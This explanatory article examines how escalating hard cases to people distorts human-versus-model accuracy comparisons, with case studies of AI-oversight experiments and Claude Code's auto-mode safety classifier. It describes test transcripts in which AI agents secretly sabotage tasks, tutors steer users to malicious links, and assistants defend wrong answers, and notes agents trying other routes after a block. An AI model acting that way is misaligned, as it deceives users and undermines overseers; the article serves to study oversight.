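# Comparing human and model accuracy when hard cases are escalated to people

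## How escalation distorts accuracy comparisons

Escalation means letting a model decide routine cases and handing the uncertain or risky ones to a person. Machine-learning researchers call it deferral. It is used in content moderation, medical diagnosis, credit scoring and the supervision of AI agents. Because people are slow and expensive, escalation saves their time for cases where an error is likely or would be serious.

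A system that escalates hard cases to people produces two accuracy figures, one for the cases the model decided and one for the cases people decided. Comparing these figures to judge who is more accurate is usually a mistake, because the system deliberately gives the model and people different cases. If the model scores 95% and the reviewers 75%, the reviewers may be worse at the job, or they may have received all the hard cases. This bias can be called a "routing confound", because the factors that determine who decides a case also affect how likely the decision is to be right.

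Medical researchers call the same problem "confounding by indication". *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, describes it as occurring when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of a disease, itself predicts the outcome. *Association Between Rehabilitation Frequency and Functional Outcomes After Burn Injury* found that intensive-care patients received the most frequent therapy and still had the worst scars. The largest and deepest burns went to intensive care, which explains the pattern without any harm from the therapy. In the same study, ward patients seemed to end up with better scars than outpatients, even though the outpatients had smaller burns. But the outpatients also had more burns of mixed depth, which predict bad scars, and the ward's advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this difference.

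### From case to recorded result

A case may be a post, a scan, a loan application or a command proposed by a coding agent. For each case, the model gives an answer and a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A router, meaning the rule, model or person that decides where each case goes, compares the score with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the model's answer stands. If it is below, a human reviewer decides the case. Later, somebody checks the final decision against a reference standard, the verdict or outcome that counts as the correct answer. The log records which channel (model or human) decided the case and whether the decision was right.

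*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that, if the confidence scores are accurate, the threshold that minimizes cost is one minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of acting on a wrong answer. If errors are four times as costly as reviews, the model should act only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of enterprise agents, tested rules that accept answers above a threshold and send the rest to people. Averaged over 496 policies, these rules sent 53.0% of cases to review. The study also tested a router that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the model's confidence. Those answers were right 49.3% of the time, against 75.7% for a definite yes or no, so this router would also have given people the cases on which the model did worst.

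Comparisons of human and model accuracy depend on what information the human has and how the correct answer is defined. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a person who sees information that the model lacks, such as a doctor who can order more tests. The human's accuracy then reflects better evidence as well as better judgement. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use the recorded human decision as the correct answer in their experiments. That is sensible for studying when models escalate, but it cannot support a comparison of human and model accuracy, because the human is always counted as correct.

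Analysts usually report the model's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on those cases. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives both for a small test in which an AI agent investigated 60 cases and got 39 right, or 65.0%. After looking at the agent's failures, the researchers wrote an escalation rule that sent two of the 60 cases to human review, for a coverage of 96.7%. The agent had gotten both of those cases wrong, so excluding them raised its accuracy to 67.2% (39 of 58) even though it had not improved on any case.

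Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, point out that a model's selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on the cases it keeps, represents its overall accuracy only if those cases are a random subset of all cases. A working router does not assign cases at random, so channels can differ greatly in case mix, meaning the difficulty, type and base rate of the cases they receive. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a model that looked for animals in camera-trap photographs deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 images. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

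The mix of cases that reviewers receive also depends on which model escalates them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy level at which each of eight models would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and neither size nor model family predicted it. Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy. Swapping one model for another may therefore change the reviewers' recorded accuracy even if the reviewers stay the same.

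### A better judge with a worse record

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The human is better at both, with 97% and 75%. The router sends every hard case to the human and leaves every easy case with the model.

| | 800 easy cases | 200 hard cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 760 right (95%), logged | 120 right (60%), not logged | 880 right (88.0%) |
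| Human | 776 right (97%), not logged | 150 right (75%), logged | 926 right (92.6%) |
| Pipeline | 760 right, by the model | 150 right, by the human | 910 right (91.0%) |

In the log, the model is 95% accurate and the human reviewers are 75% accurate. A manager who took those figures at face value would think the model was 20 points better and might dismiss the reviewers, which would lower overall accuracy from 91.0% to 88.0%. Sending every case to the reviewers would instead raise it to 92.6%, but would require 800 more reviews.

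Half of the cells that matter in this table are missing from any real log. Statisticians have a standard way to talk about such gaps. Each case has two potential outcomes, the result it would have in one channel and the result it would have in the other, and normally only one of them ever comes to light. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, applied this idea to deferral. Let T(0) be 1 if the model's answer to a case is right and 0 if it is wrong, let T(1) be the same for the human, and let G be 1 if the router escalates the case and 0 if it does not. The log then holds

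T = G × T(1) + (1 − G) × T(0),

which is the human's result for an escalated case and the model's result for any other. The difference T(1) − T(0) is what escalation does to a single case. It is +1 where the human corrects the model, −1 where the human replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 where both are right or both wrong. Averaged over the escalated cases, it gives the effect on the escalated: human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same escalated cases. In the example it is 75 − 60, or 15 points (which, multiplied by the escalated share of one fifth, gives the pipeline's three-point gain over the model alone).

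With these terms the misleading gap in the log comes apart into two pieces:

- the effect on the escalated, 75 − 60 = +15 points
- the model's accuracy on escalated cases minus its accuracy on retained ones, 60 − 95 = −35 points

The two pieces add up to the −20 points in the log. The second piece doesn't depend on human accuracy. It measures how much harder the escalated cases are for the model. As the router gets better at picking out the model's likely errors, this piece grows and the raw comparison becomes less trustworthy.

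The reviewers' recorded accuracy also depends on the escalation threshold. Suppose the router uses a threshold that escalates more cases, and 100 of the easy ones now go to the reviewers too. They get 247 of 300 right, so their recorded accuracy rises from 75% to 82.3%, even though their skill on each kind of case hasn't changed.

Quite different facts can produce the same log, so analyzing it more carefully would not help. If the unlogged accuracies were instead 80% for the model on hard cases and 90% for the human on easy ones, the log would still contain 95%, 75% and an overall 91.0%. But the model would be more accurate than the human on both kinds of case. It would reach 92.0% alone, compared with 87.0% for the human alone, and escalation would lower accuracy on average. Without further assumptions, the log restricts the model's accuracy over all 1,000 cases only to between 76% and 96%,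 and the human's to between 15% and 95%.

### The opposite error

Running the model on the escalated cases as well allows a fair comparison on those cases, because the model and the people then judge the same mix. This is often easy to do, since the model can answer without anyone acting on the answer. However, the result doesn't establish which is more accurate in general.

In another hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are retained and 200 are escalated. The model is right on 730 of the retained cases (91.25%) and 120 of the escalated ones (60%), or 85% overall. The human is right on 85% of each group, so the two are equally accurate overall, but the human leads by 25 percentage points on the escalated cases.

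That lead arises because the router chose cases the model was likely to get wrong, without regard to where the human was weak. The model leads by 6.25 points on the retained cases, and there are four times as many of them, so each judge gets 50 more answers right than the other on the set where it leads. If an evaluator instead selected the 200 cases on which the reviewers felt least sure, the model might well come out ahead. The camera-trap figures suggest how strong this kind of selection can be in practice. A reviewer could comfortably beat the model's 57.7% on the deferred photographs and still be less accurate than the model on the other 149,000 or so.

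The 25-point gap is real, and it is a strong reason to keep escalating those cases. The pipeline gets 900 cases right (730 + 170), or 90.0%, five points more than either the model or people alone. The gap does not justify hiring enough people to review every case, because they would be no more accurate overall than the model alone.

### Simpson's paradox and the causal graph

The first worked example is a case of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. In the example, the human is more accurate than the model on both easy and hard cases but less accurate overall.

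*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes a well-known medical example of the paradox, a comparison of open surgery with a less invasive procedure for kidney stones. Surgery succeeded more often on small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and on large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), yet less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%). About three quarters of the patients with large stones had surgery, and about three quarters of those with small stones had the other procedure. The standard correction is to compare the treatments within each stone size, then weight both sets of results by the same mix of sizes. With the study's mix of 357 small-stone and 343 large-stone patients, the success rate is 83.3% for surgery and 77.9% for the other procedure.

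Splitting the kidney-stone patients by stone size worked because 87 patients with small stones had surgery and 80 with large stones did not. A strict escalation rule removes this overlap. If the router sends every hard case to people and no easy ones, the log has no human verdicts on easy cases, and splitting it by difficulty leaves only one judge in each group. The missing condition is what statisticians call positivity, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of going to each channel. Escalation can also distort the comparison without Simpson's paradox. In the second worked example, the human leads in only one of the two groups, so the overall ranking does not reverse in both, but the log still shows a gap (91.25% against 85%) between equally good judges.

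A small graph shows where the bias enters. Each arrow stands for a direct causal influence.

```
            Difficulty
            /        \
           v          v
      Routing -----> Correctness
```

A comparison of judges is meant to measure the arrow from routing to correctness, which represents the effect of having a person decide a case instead of the model. But routing and correctness also vary together because difficulty influences both, and this second connection (a "back-door path" in causal inference) is unrelated to who judges better. An analyst can remove it by comparing cases of equal difficulty, which requires a good measure of difficulty and cases from both channels at each level. Alternatively, the operator can cut the arrow from difficulty to routing by sending some cases to a channel at random. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the paradox cannot arise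 when the grouping variable is uncorrelated with the treatment. Random audits rely on the same principle, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to sample both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment.

"Difficulty" in the graph means everything about a case that affects both where it goes and whether a decision on it is right. Choe and colleagues show that when an abstaining model sees only the input, and the test data are independent of its training data, the input accounts for all of the unwanted connection between routing and correctness, because the model has no access to the correct answer. Difficulty is harder to measure when a person routes the cases. A doctor may send a scan to a colleague because of something the patient said in the corridor, and if nobody wrote it down, no adjustment can remove its influence.

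Some variables should stay out of the adjustment because they are consequences of the routing. For example, a reviewer who faces an unbroken run of hard cases may tire and make more mistakes. Holding that fatigue fixed would hide part of the effect of escalation. Analysts cannot identify these variables from the data alone; they also need to know how the pipeline works.

### Three questions, three answers

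People who ask whether the model or the human is more accurate may be making different decisions. To choose a single judge for all the work, they need to know who is more accurate over all cases. To decide whether a given batch of cases should keep going to reviewers, they need to know who is more accurate on the escalated cases. To decide whether to run the combined system at all, they need to know whether it is more accurate than either judge alone. The two worked examples give different answers to these questions, although the model has the higher accuracy in both logs.

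| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Logged accuracy, model and human | 95% and 75% | 91.25% and 85% |
| Over all cases, model and human | 88.0% and 92.6% | 85.0% and 85.0% |
| Human's lead on the escalated cases | 15 points | 25 points |
| Pipeline | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Does the pipeline beat either judge alone? | Only the model | Both |

A log does contain the pipeline's own accuracy, provided the reference standard is sound. What it lacks is anything to compare that figure with.

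People may not be better than the model at the cases it finds hard. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that is bad at recognising non-pigmented melanomas and passes possible cases to a doctor who is even worse at recognising them. Each escalation looks prudent, but on average they lower accuracy. They conclude that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline rather than the model alone.

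A pipeline can perform poorly even when its judges have different strengths. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and AI on 3,957 AI-oversight items. The AI was right on 65.3% and committees of people on 62.5%. A perfect router, one that always picked a right answer when either side had one, would have reached 78.0%. But across the 260 configurations the researchers tested, the best routing policy in each averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge. A router helps only if it sends people more model errors that they would correct than right answers that they would spoil, and the judges' overall accuracies don't show whether it does.

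### What is missing in each case

The nine cases below differ mainly in which part of the table is empty. For the oversight questions and the dangerous commands, both people and machines gave verdicts, so the gaps are comparatively small. When models abstain on different cases, the answers they withheld are missing. When cases are deferred by a known threshold, the model's answers on them may also be missing, but the score and the cut-off are known, and cases just on either side of the cut-off are similar. In breast screening, the radiologists chose when to use AI, and the full set of reasons for their choices is missing.

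Some bail decisions can't be checked against an outcome, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Where escalation changes how reviewers work, the data also lack the verdicts they would have given without it. When a customer chat reaches a person after an AI agent has failed, the person takes over a conversation that has already gone badly, and the log doesn't show how the same customer would have fared with a human from the start. Random audits fill some of these gaps by collecting verdicts that the router would not have requested.

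## Oversight questions answered by both people and a model

In a fully crossed design, the model and people both judge every case. Researchers can choose any routing rule afterwards, work out what a pipeline's log would have contained under that rule, and compare that log with how the model and people did on the same cases.

Before Shi and colleagues collected their data, an overlapping team ran an experiment of this kind with one model, GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. It covered 1,886 questions from nine sources. Six of the sources test knowledge, reasoning, web search or the reading of long texts. The other three consist of transcripts, and the judge has to decide whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously:

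- SHADE-Arena (106 transcripts): an AI agent does routine office work and may also pursue a hidden harmful task, such as moving money to an unauthorised account.
- Hidden Agenda (100): an AI tutor may be steering the user towards a secret goal, such as clicking a suspicious link.
- Web of Lies (100): an assistant discusses factual questions and may be under instructions to defend wrong answers.

The researchers recruited 420 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and collected three answers to each question. They did not choose participants for expertise in the subject. Participants could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so "unassisted" here means only that they did not see GPT-5-mini's answers.

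The model answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its verdict. The researchers also asked it how confident it was, then calibrated these scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed at about that level of confidence. They fitted the calibration on 40% of the questions and tested on the other 60%. They excluded a set of 300 trivia questions from the routing tests because the model got 98.3% of them right, which left 1,586 questions, 952 of them for testing.

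On those 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time. Individual people were right 43.5% of the time, and their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model's 19-point lead over the majority is weak evidence about oversight in general, because the researchers had looked for datasets on which AI substantially outperforms laypeople. Shi and colleagues later selected datasets that left more room for model errors and found a gap of less than three points.

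The deception scores also rest on a doubtful reference standard. The researchers labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive if the agent completed its hidden task and innocent if it did not, so a judge who spotted a failed attempt at sabotage would get no credit for it. Shi and colleagues, who reused these transcripts, read one in which raters had seemed to trust the model's "suspicious" verdict too much, and found that the agent had in fact leaked the data.

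### What the log would have contained

The team selected 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. These made up about a tenth of most of the datasets and about a fifth of one set of reasoning puzzles. A pipeline could send these questions to people and have the model answer the rest.

The test portion contained 122 of the 191 questions. The model was right on 46 of them, or 37.7%, while individual people averaged 28.4%. The model was right on 656 of all 952 test questions, and so on 610 of the other 830, which gives an estimate of about 73% for its accuracy on the questions it would have kept. In the log, the model would then appear about 45 points more accurate than the reviewers, compared with about nine points on the same questions. Routing accounts for the other 36 points or so.

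The 28.4% is an average over people's individual answers. Their majority answer was right on 43 of the 122 questions (35.2%), only three fewer than the model. The individual figure suits a pipeline with one reviewer per case, and the majority figure suits one with a small panel. In either case, the model's lead is weak evidence that it is better at these questions. A statistical model fitted to the individual answers showed no significant difference between people and the model.

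Panel size can distort even a fully crossed comparison. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues found that their unassisted group had about seven votes per question because of leftover answers, while the groups with AI assistance had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful when it was not, and they removed the extra answers. They also found that their software had silently discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers on another dataset because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but had discarded almost none from one of the assisted groups.

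With GPT-5-mini, routing exaggerates the model's lead over people, but in an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), it reverses the ranking. In that experiment, 475 people and a model with a search engine checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority answer among people on 80.6%. The model rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers took the share of matching ratings as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were more accurate (71.3%) than the model (60.5%). The published totals imply that the model was right on about 92% of the others.

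| | Model, retained cases | Model, escalated cases | People, escalated cases | Lead in the log | Lead on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and individuals | about 73% | 37.7% | 28.4% | model, 45 points | model, 9 points |
| GPT-5-mini and majority votes | about 73% | 37.7% | 35.2% | model, 38 points | model, 2.5 points |
| Fact-checking model and majority votes | about 92% | 60.5% | 71.3% | model, 21 points | people, 11 points |

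Someone who saw only the fact-checking log might drop the reviewers, which would lower accuracy from 89.3% to 87.7%. The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues picked a threshold that did well on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. But they found that the reviewers and model together beat the model alone at a range of thresholds.

### Why routing gained so little

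In the GPT-5-mini experiment, the best routing rules gave correct answers to 69.3% of the 952 test questions, 0.4 points (four questions) more than the model alone. The researchers put their chance of detecting an effect this small at 5.4%, so the gain could easily be noise. Three of the four extra correct answers came from web-search questions and one from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correct answer on that set was always the first option, which people chose 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions. The gain on GPQA Diamond may therefore be partly due to this flaw in the test.

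The team tried several escalation rules. The simplest escalated a question if the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Another added a threshold for the person's confidence. A more selective rule escalated only if the model's confidence was below both its threshold and the person's confidence. All of them left between 93% and 99% of questions with the model.

Routing a question to a person raises accuracy when the person corrects the model's mistake, but lowers it when they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The overall effect depends on how many questions only people get right and whether the router can identify them.

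The table below sorts the questions by who got them right, using majority answers. The counts for the low-confidence questions follow from the published accuracies of people, the model and a perfect router.

| | All 952 test questions | 122 low-confidence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 (41.0%) | 24 (19.7%) |
| Only the model right | 266 (27.9%) | 22 (18.0%) |
| Only people right | 85 (8.9%) | 19 (15.6%) |
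| Neither right | 211 (22.2%) | 57 (46.7%) |

People were right on only 85 of the questions the model got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the number would have been about 148, since people were right on 49.9% of all questions and the model was wrong on 31.1%. But questions that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too.

The routers also missed most of the 85, sending nine to people and leaving 76 with the model. The net gain was four answers, so they must also have replaced about five right answers with wrong ones. A better threshold would not have helped much, since even the best one, chosen using the test answers, reached only 69.5%.

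Low confidence mostly picked out questions that neither people nor the model answered correctly. The model's average calibrated confidence was 0.52 where both were wrong, 0.65 where only people were right, and 0.77 where only the model was right. Among the 122 low-confidence questions, people could correct the model more often than usual, but the share that neither got right more than doubled. Sending all 122 to a panel would have gained 19 correct answers and lost 22.

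Confidence was least useful on the deception transcripts. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring it and scored each by AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. All 39 scored about 0.5, the same as random. Yet 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right came from these transcripts, which made up less than a fifth of the test. On SHADE-Arena alone, people could have corrected the model on 14 of 64 transcripts, but the best routing rules gained nothing. The labels are doubtful, so it is hard to know how many of the 14 were real corrections.

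Shi and colleagues found more for people to correct, perhaps because their two judges were closer in accuracy. People were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of items with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.2% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model's mistakes overlapped more with the other model's than with people's. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall, so a less accurate reviewer can still be worth consulting. But the routers had the same trouble finding the cases people could correct, and three of them all missed about 59% of the possible human corrections on deception and unsafe-action tasks.

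A router might do better if it used the type of question instead of the model's confidence. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, people tended to catch social manipulation, such as a chatbot trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links. People also did well on facts that a single web search could settle. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for an AI router and tested it on their own questions. On average, it scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. It did better than the AI alone on one deception dataset and worse on a set of questions about world cultures. The patterns were based on small numbers of disagreements, often fewer than 15 per dataset, which may explain why they didn't carry over.

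### When reviewers see the model's suggestions

Because reviewers in a real pipeline often see the model's output, the team tested two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. In "top-2 assistance", 46 new participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. In "subtask delegation", another 59 saw the question broken into smaller parts. The model answered the parts where its confidence was high, the person helped with the rest, and the model combined the results into a final answer.

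With top-2 assistance, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Splitting the questions by whether the model was right suggests that this gain is not good evidence that people, with a little help, can catch the model's mistakes.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top-2 assistance | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
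| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Each group gave 366 answers. The assisted group gave 36 more right answers than the unassisted group, and 24 of those 36 were on questions the model got right.

A reviewer who always copied the model's verdict would have scored 37.7%, almost the same as the assisted group. Participants adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Even their gain on questions the model got wrong may not have come from independent checking, because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

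Assistance helped the pipeline mostly because reviewers overruled fewer of the model's right answers. Unassisted individuals corrected the model 44 times and overruled a right answer 78 times. With assistance, they corrected it 56 times and overruled a right answer 54 times. Escalation lowered accuracy by nine points without assistance and left it roughly unchanged with assistance, so the operator would have done about as well by not escalating these questions.

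Subtask delegation did not produce the same pattern of reliance, but the majority answer was wrong on all 17 low-confidence deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model split this case into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

The low-confidence subsets included only six transcripts from SHADE-Arena and four from Web of Lies, so the results for single datasets are very weak evidence. Shi and colleagues' larger collection provides stronger evidence that suggestions make people repeat the model's errors. They showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of three-person panels fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with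 it, while overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% against 61.7%). When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters seldom chose the right one. On one deception dataset, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one 11% of the time in such cases. There is no evidence that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall in panel accuracy.

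GPT-5-mini's suggestions did not lower people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong, but Sonnet's did. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues gave assistance on every question, including those where the model was confidently wrong. On GPT-5-mini's low-confidence errors, unassisted individuals were right only 19.3% of the time, so there were fewer correct answers for its suggestions to change.

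The kind of assistance raters see seems to matter a lot. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance on the fact-checking task. Showing the model's explanation, confidence and verdict led raters to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the model was right without hurting when it was wrong, and raised the accuracy of the whole pipeline from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the benefit faded as raters gained practice, and the assistance that revealed more of the model's opinion became harmful.

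### Stronger models

All the GPT-5-mini figures depend on one model and one pool of crowd workers. Specialists might correct many more of the model's mistakes, particularly on the science questions. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes and probably escalate different questions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a way to estimate the effect of a new model without repeating the human experiment. Participants saw an AI's calibrated estimate x of the probability that a statement was true, then judged whether it was true or false. V(x) is the share of statements people classify correctly when they see x. Acting on the AI's estimate alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so sending a statement to a person improves accuracy only if V(x) is higher than that. Comparing people and the AI on statements with the same x removes the difference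 in case mix.

With GPT-4o as the AI, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people along with its estimate. Leaving out the estimate made no detectable difference to accuracy. Estimates close to 50% gave people little information, and people gave too little weight to the more informative estimates on confident cases.

Agarwal and colleagues then kept the measured V(x) but used estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and its accuracy was only negligibly higher than full automation's. Their calculation assumes that people do equally well at a given x whichever model produced it. If the statements that are hard for a stronger model are also harder for people, the calculation may overestimate even that small advantage.

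## Dangerous commands shown to people and a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it needs the user's approval for most of these actions. In auto mode, a second model (the classifier) approves or blocks them instead. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August, saying that it catches more dangerous commands than manual review. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode.

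Anthropic supported the change with figures on how often users approve prompts, a comparison of harm in real sessions, and an experiment in which people and the classifier judged the same commands. The experiment is by far the best evidence, because the other two don't compare people and the classifier on the same mix of cases.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Shell commands and most other actions go to a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt, and anything it flags gets a slower second assessment. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't lead it to approve an action. After a block, the agent usually tries another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row,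 or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

People who use auto mode therefore still decide some cases, but a very unusual selection of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar system at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an automated reviewer judged 720, denied seven and left three for the user.

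### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. They may well do so, but an approval rate can't establish it, because the rate also depends on how many prompts are dangerous. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, b the share of dangerous prompts that people block, and f the share of safe prompts that they block. Then

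share of prompts rejected = d × b + (1 − d) × f.

The usage data give only the overall rejection rate, which is 3%. Perfect reviewers would produce that figure if 3% of prompts were for dangerous commands. Reviewers who approved every dangerous command and rejected 3% of the safe ones would produce about the same figure if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous. The figure is informative only if dangerous commands are common. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, for example, people could be blocking at most 30% of them. But Anthropic expects most prompts to be for safe, routine commands.

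An experiment with a simulated personal assistant shows how much the approval rate depends on the base rate of overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise the assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They approved about 73% of actions overall. If only one action in a hundred were overreach, the same error rates would produce an approval rate of 93.6%, close to the figure Anthropic gave in March.

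Automated reviewers approve even more requests than human users do, so they would look more careless if judged by approval rates alone. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests in one test, but it denied 90.3% of synthetic requests in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

Users also affect which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. As these rules spread, the mix of remaining prompts changes, which can change the approval rate. The rise from 93% to 97% is therefore not good evidence that people became less careful. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users don't approve everything. But they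 may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rates for plans and permission prompts measure different things.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about attention, from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. These self-reports don't show how often the developers approved something dangerous.

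Even an attentive user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt whether a command is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show the command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. If this is the main problem, improving the prompts might help more than reducing their number.

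### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is roughly the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level the company tested.

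However, users chose the mode themselves. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice did their riskiest work in manual mode. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at preventing it. This confounding by indication affects the outcome Anthropic measured, because the most severe accidents happen on production systems.

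Other differences could favour manual mode. Cautious users may have been more likely to keep it. Auto mode also lets the agent work longer without interruption, so each session probably contains more actions and more chances to cause harm. Anthropic reports no adjustment for these differences, unlike the researchers in the breast-screening case below.

The restriction to flagged sessions is a separate problem. The announcement doesn't say what share of sessions in each mode the monitoring flagged. Suppose it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because they were longer:

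| Hypothetical figures | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| As a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| As a share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

In this example, auto mode has a higher rate of detected harm even though the published percentages are the same. The true flagging rates could equally widen the gap in auto mode's favour. Anthropic could avoid both problems by randomly assigning consenting users' sessions to a mode and grading a random sample from each mode.

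### Two verdicts on the same command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands. As with the oversight questions, every case received both a human and a model verdict, but here only one person saw each prompt.

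Anthropic published four numbers: people blocked 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, the classifier alone blocked 800, and people alone blocked 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

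McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two judges on paired yes-or-no verdicts, and it uses only the cases where they disagree. The 247 cases where they agree add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the difference. The classifier's lead is (800 − 6) / 1,053, or 75.4 percentage points.

If people and the classifier were equally likely to block a dangerous command, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the 806 disagreements should split about 403 to 403. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

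(800 − 6)² / (800 + 6) ≈ 782.

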